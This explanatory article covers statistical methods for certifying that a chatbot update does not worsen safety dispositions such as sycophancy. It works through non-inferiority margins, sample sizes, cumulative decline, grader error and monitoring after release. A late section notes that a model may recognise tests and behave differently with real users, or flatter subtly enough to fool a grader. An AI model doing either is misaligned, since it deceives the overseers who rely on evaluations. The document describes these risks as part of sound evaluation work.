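Under OpenAI's rule, a new version can count as comparable to the old one because the test was too small to show a significant difference. Suppose the current version replies safely to 97% of prompts and the new version to only 93%, while the developer will accept a drop of at most 2 percentage points. If the developer tests each version on 200 prompts, the difference will fail to reach significance more than half the time. With 2,000 prompts each, it will almost always be significant.

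*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) includes an example in which the true score falls by 20 points, the limit is 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 10 points. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects a fall beyond the limit would release it 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a rule that requires evidence that the fall is within the limit.

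### Non-inferiority and equivalence

The second rule is a non-inferiority test. The developer first fixes a margin $m$, the largest worsening it will tolerate. If $\Delta$ is the new version's true score minus the old one's, and higher scores are better, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \Delta\le -m \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ \Delta>-m.$$

The developer assumes that the new version is unacceptably worse until the data rule this out. The easiest way to apply the test is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change and check that all of it lies above $-m$. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, this amounts to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, so a version that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing. For a score where higher is worse, such as sycophancy, the whole interval must lie below $+m$.

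Here are four possible results with a margin of 2 points:

| Change in safe replies (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (−1.4 to 1.4) | No | Yes |
| −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | Yes | Yes |
| −1.0 (−3.5 to 1.5) | No | Not shown |
| −3.5 (−4.5 to −2.5) | Yes | No |

The −1.0 results show that the two questions can have different answers. In one, the new version is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the developer had decided to accept. In the other, the difference is not significant, but the new version could be 3 points worse.

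Sometimes a change in either direction is unwelcome. For example, a model that refuses more requests frustrates people, and one that refuses fewer may help someone do harm. An equivalence test covers both directions, with the null hypothesis $|\Delta|\ge m$. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, and a version passes if the 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$.

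A claim of non-inferiority means little without the margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The trial set a margin of 8 points and measured a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so it established non-inferiority. With a margin of 2 points, the same data would not have done so.

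### How many prompts a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95% at the 5% significance level, a developer needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.97\times0.03+0.95\times0.05)}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

independent prompts per version. To have the same chance of showing that a new version is no more than 2 points worse, when both are really at 97%, it needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.97\times 0.03}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}140.$$

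The second figure is lower only because it is based on the assumption that nothing has changed. If the new version is really 1 point worse, the developer needs about 5,300 prompts to show that the drop is within the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

These figures treat the two sets of results as unrelated. Usually, though, both versions answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference on each prompt, which removes the variation the versions share:

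$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B).$$

With yes-or-no marks, the number of prompts needed depends mainly on how often the versions disagree. If 1% of prompts go from safe to unsafe and 1% go the other way, about 390 prompts are enough to show non-inferiority, instead of 1,140. If 3% become unsafe and 1% become safe, detecting the 2-point fall takes about 780 prompts instead of 1,500.

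Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured this disagreement in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median was 12% of items, about five times the median difference in accuracy. Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points at that rate takes 1,855 items, about a quarter of what an unpaired comparison would need. But 1,855 items are too few for the stated 80% power, because Singh's formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, and when the models are truly equal, both pass only 60% of the time. Reaching 80% takes almost 40% more items. Successive versions may disagree more often than a model and its compressed copy, and would then need even more.

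Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of prompts needed. Prompts that share a text or paraphrase the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 unrelated prompts. In one reading test that Miller examined, accounting for this tripled the standard error, and a developer would need about nine times as many questions to offset that. In Kaplan's data, similarity among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the number of prompts needed from 1,140 to about 3,400.

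### A sycophancy score from start to finish

This case uses the invented flattery test from earlier as its sycophancy test. The test has 350 prompts with two replies to each, and the current model version scores 20%. The other figures in this case are also invented, except for the statistical constants.

The developer starts with the noise. As before, scores from repeated runs of the unchanged model have a standard deviation of 1 point. A comparison of two versions has noise from both, and an update may also affect some prompts more than others, so another set of prompts could have given a different answer. Miller's formula combines these:

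$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.018+0.07/2+0.07/2}{350}}\approx 0.016.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is how much the true change varies between prompts, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are how much each version's replies to one prompt vary, and $K$ is the number of replies per prompt. The standard error is 1.6 points, and the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times that, or 4.4 points.

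In an A/B test lasting several weeks, the share of regular users who say the assistant has changed clearly increases only when sycophancy rises by about 12 points. In a reader study like the one designed earlier, people start calling a rise important at 10 points.

The developer also runs a trial in which people discuss a plan that independent advisers consider bad, using versions of the model with different levels of sycophancy. Near the current score, each extra point of sycophancy leads 2 more people in 1,000 to go through with the plan, with a confidence interval from 1 to 3. The developer decides that an update may add at most 6 such people per 1,000, though it can't determine from statistics alone whether 6 is the right limit. If 10 million people a month ask for this kind of advice, that limit allows up to 60,000 more bad decisions a month, which might persuade the developer to choose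 a lower number.

| Question | Rise in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| What can the current test reliably detect? | 4.4 points |
| What do regular users notice? | 12 points |
| What do readers call important? | 10 points |
| What adds 6 bad decisions per 1,000 people, on the best estimate? | 3 points |
| What adds 6 if the effect is at the top of its interval? | 2 points |

The margin should come from the strictest threshold that applies to the update. Here that is the threshold based on decision outcomes, because people are making worse decisions without noticing why. Given the uncertainty in the trial, the developer chooses a margin of 2 points. The 10 points from the reader study would be reasonable if the only concern were an annoying tone. The trial's slope holds only near the current score because dose-response curves can bend, so the developer will need to check the margin again if the score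 moves far from 20%.

The smallest detectable change, 4.4 points, is more than twice the margin, so the current test can't enforce the margin. Collecting more replies to the same 350 prompts wouldn't solve this, because differences between the prompts would keep the smallest detectable change at about 2.0 points even with unlimited replies. The developer therefore writes more prompts. With 1,040 prompts and four replies to each, the standard error falls to 0.71 points, which is just low enough to give an update that leaves sycophancy unchanged an 80% chance of passing. Reducing the model's randomness to get steadier scores would be a mistake because, as Miller warns, it changes the behavior being tested and can increase the variation between prompts.

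With this larger test, the interval extends 1.4 points on either side of the measured change, so an update passes only if its measured rise is below 0.6 points. An update that really raised sycophancy by 2 points would pass 2.5% of the time, compared with half the time if the measured rise itself only had to be below the 2-point limit.

On the old test, the first candidate's sycophancy is 1.5 points higher (interval −1.6 to 4.6), which isn't significant, so the versions would count as comparable under a rule like OpenAI's. On the larger test, the rise is 2.3 points (0.9 to 3.7) and the candidate fails. The developer keeps the old version in service and adjusts the training. It then tests the revised candidate on fresh prompts, because it used the results on the first set to make the revision. The change is now −0.2 points (−1.6 to 1.2), and the update passes.

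If the developer couldn't run a larger test, it could keep the old version, find a more precise measure or openly accept a larger risk. Raising the margin to 4.4 points would mean accepting up to 13 more bad decisions per 1,000 people, at the top of the trial's interval. Researchers sometimes build such an adjustment into the rule for setting the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points because that is the smallest margin its paired comparisons can establish. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the larger of a share of a known improvement and a multiple of the standard error, although the standard error never determined the margin in its own data. Such a rule gives a developer with a worse test a looser limit. *CoVeR* (2026) handles the problem better. One of its tests couldn't reliably resolve a 1-point margin, and the paper reports this as a lack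 of statistical power and leaves the question open.

### Harms too rare for anyone to notice

Sycophancy is common enough for a user to form some impression of it. Suppose instead that a model gives instructions that could kill someone in 0.01% of conversations, and an update raises this to 0.02%. Under the ideal-observer formula, a person would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to detect the change, which would take about 450 years per version at ten conversations a week. Yet the update would add 100,000 cases per billion conversations. A threshold for this kind of harm should therefore not depend on what users notice. A 2-point margin is also unsuitable, because it would permit a rate about 200 times as high as the original.

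A developer can set a limit on the rate itself instead of on the change. *RADE* does this for harms it considers too severe to trade off against usefulness, giving each a maximum probability. The developer could base the limit on how many cases it is prepared to answer for. If the limit is 0.02%, finding no cases in 15,000 representative conversations would show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. But a model with a true rate of 0.01% would pass that test only 22% of the time, because it would usually produce at least one case.

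A test needs fewer prompts if they are difficult ones on which the model fails more often. About 430 per version are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%. The developer then has to assume that failures in ordinary use rise in proportion, which it can check only with a great deal of real traffic.

### Small declines that add up

A margin applied to one update at a time doesn't limit the total decline over many updates. If each of ten successive updates lowers the score by 1 point, all ten pass a 2-point margin, but the total loss is 10 points. A model that started with 97% safe replies would end with 87%, so its rate of unsafe replies would more than quadruple, from 3% to 13%.

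Drug researchers call this "bio-creep", which can happen when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. They used a 5-point margin for both sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update also had to improve at least one of the two.

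In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each step looked acceptable, but every two steps left the software worse on both measures. In another, the proposed versions first improved steadily and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement.

| Compare each update with | Final sensitivity, gradual decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then ups and downs |
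|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version led to a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation, more than the margin for a single update. Comparing each update with the first version limited the loss to about 1 point. A chatbot developer could likewise compare each update with a fixed reference version. In the example of ten 1-point declines, the second update would then already be at the limit.

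The second simulation shows the weakness of a fixed reference. Once the software was much better than the first version, almost any later version could pass, so the manufacturer could release versions that lost much of the improvement. Feng and colleagues avoided both problems with a policy that compares each candidate with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals. The August 2026 update to ChatGPT was better than the May version on self-harm, but under such a policy it would also have had to match the June version.

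In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, this policy approved updates more slowly than the simpler rules. Its guarantees also depend on fairly stable conditions, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge and a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), emphasizes. What people ask a chatbot changes all the time, so the developer should rerun the old versions on current prompts instead of relying on their old scores. Rerunning them also prevents a lucky score from becoming a standard that no later version can meet. For a disposition like refusal, where more isn't always better, a fixed band around a target makes more sense than treating the highest score as the best.

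### Many dispositions and many candidates

A developer that tests 20 dispositions for any significant change, each at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The standard correction is to require stronger evidence for each change. This is sensible when an alarm only starts an investigation, but dangerous when an update is released unless a test detects harm. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update that exceeded the limit very slightly in one category. With that category alone, a rule that released anything without detected harm let the update through 92.7% of the time. With 32 categories and the standard correction, it did so 99.7% of the time, because the correction made harm even harder to establish. Non-inferiority testing let the update through 2.6% of the time.

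Non-inferiority tests need no such correction if a version must pass all of them. A version that is unacceptably worse on sycophancy still has to pass the sycophancy test, and adding 19 other tests doesn't make that easier. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for live experiments at Spotify, but shows that the developer must correct each test's power for the number of tests. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the chance of passing all 20 is about 1%. Raising it to 80% takes roughly 2.3 times as many prompts per test, or about 2,600 instead of 1,140 in the earlier example.

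That expense is a good reason to require non-inferiority only on the few dispositions where the developer has evidence of harm. The developer could use the others to decide which replies to read. In Zhang and colleagues' trials with small image classifiers, every proposed update failed for lack of data, including some that were more accurate on average than the version they would have replaced. The trials had only 35 to 37 test images per category and used a margin of 3 points.

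Testing many candidates requires a correction. Developers often save dozens of versions during training and choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly over the limit, at least one passed an uncorrected test 97.5% of the time. Dividing the permitted error rate by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A simpler approach is to choose the best candidate on one set of prompts, then run the release test on only that candidate with a different set.

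### When the grader or the test changes the score

All these calculations assume that the developer measures both versions in the same way, but even minor differences in setup can change the scores. Singh found that changing the filter that extracts a model's final answer moved its accuracy on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%, though the model's replies were the same. Kaplan got scores up to 3 points apart from the same unmodified model on different servers, which is more than the margin in the sycophancy example. The developer should run both versions on the same servers and save every reply. Then, if it adopts a new grader, it can use that grader to score the old version's replies again.

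A grader's errors can shrink a real difference between versions, even if it makes the same errors for both. Kaplan argues that such errors cancel, which is true when nothing has changed. But Kaplan's grader for medical advice flagged only 77% of known harmful answers, and no correct ones. It would measure a true rise of 2 points in harmful answers as about 1.5, so a 2-point margin on the measured score would be too loose. Errors may also differ between versions. For example, a grader trained on blatant compliments could give a better score to a model that learns to flatter more subtly.

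A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. If a new version recognizes tests better than the old one, its score could improve while its behavior with real users stays the same or gets worse. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The questions that looked most like tests didn't show less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a model that deliberately hides its behavior. Prompts from real conversations are harder to recognize as tests. Developers should also test with reasoning both on and off, since Kaplan's 30-point difference appeared only with reasoning off.

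### Checks after release

A gradual release can catch some problems that the tests miss. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and the developer gives the new version 1% of them. If the update doubles the rate of a severe harm from 0.01% to 0.02%, it causes about ten extra cases a day at this stage, compared with 1,000 a day after a full release. With an equally large comparison group on the old version, the developer would take less than three days to collect the 235,000 conversations it needs per version.

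This assumes a perfect grader. If the grader also flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the flagged share goes from 0.11% to 0.12% between versions, and the developer needs about 1.8 million conversations per version, or 18 days. Having people check the flagged conversations would remove most of those false positives.

The developer should decide beforehand what it will measure, how often it will check and what result will make it withdraw the update. Someone who checks the data five times, using a 5% threshold each time, will see a false alarm about 14% of the time. Standard statistical methods correct for repeated checks, and Feng and colleagues used them in their simulations. For severe harms, though, a developer may reasonably accept more false alarms, because pausing a release for a day does little harm. To withdraw the update quickly, the developer also needs to have the old version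 ready for use.

### Do fixed margins invite gaming?

A margin can look scientific even when it was chosen arbitrarily. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li admit that they set their own thresholds by intuition, and warn that strict thresholds cause false alarms while lenient ones hide declines. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets its margin at 5 points because the gap between its better and worse groups of models is 30 to 48 points. But a difference that is small compared with that gap can still matter to users.

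Anyone who sees the results first can also choose a margin to fit them. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses that its 3-point margin was chosen after the data were seen. *PRISM* (2026) tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were in. All five intervals fell inside it, and the paper rightly calls the result exploratory. Even when the margin is fixed in advance, a developer could train the model on prompts like those in the test or let its behavior change by the full margin with every update.

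Developers can report the result without choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) gives the tightest margin its data support, so readers can compare it with their own limit. Every developer could do this with almost no extra effort, but someone would still have to decide whether to ship the update.

Leaving the margin unstated is also arbitrary. Singh audited 16 public claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared a margin in advance. A developer that releases any version that isn't significantly worse still has a limit on how much worse it can be, but the size of the test determines that limit. Outsiders can at least dispute a stated margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a substantive criterion instead of a round number, though one of its examples, the noise floor,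 reflects only which differences the test can detect.

Whether 2 points is a good margin for sycophancy depends on the quality of the trial behind it and on the choice to tolerate 6 more bad decisions per 1,000 people. The developer can publish both, along with the full interval for each update, and show whether the verdict would change with a margin of 1 or 3 points. The rule would be harder to exploit if the developer kept some prompts secret, replaced them regularly and compared each update with earlier approved versions. An independent tester could hold the secret prompts so that the people training the model never see them.
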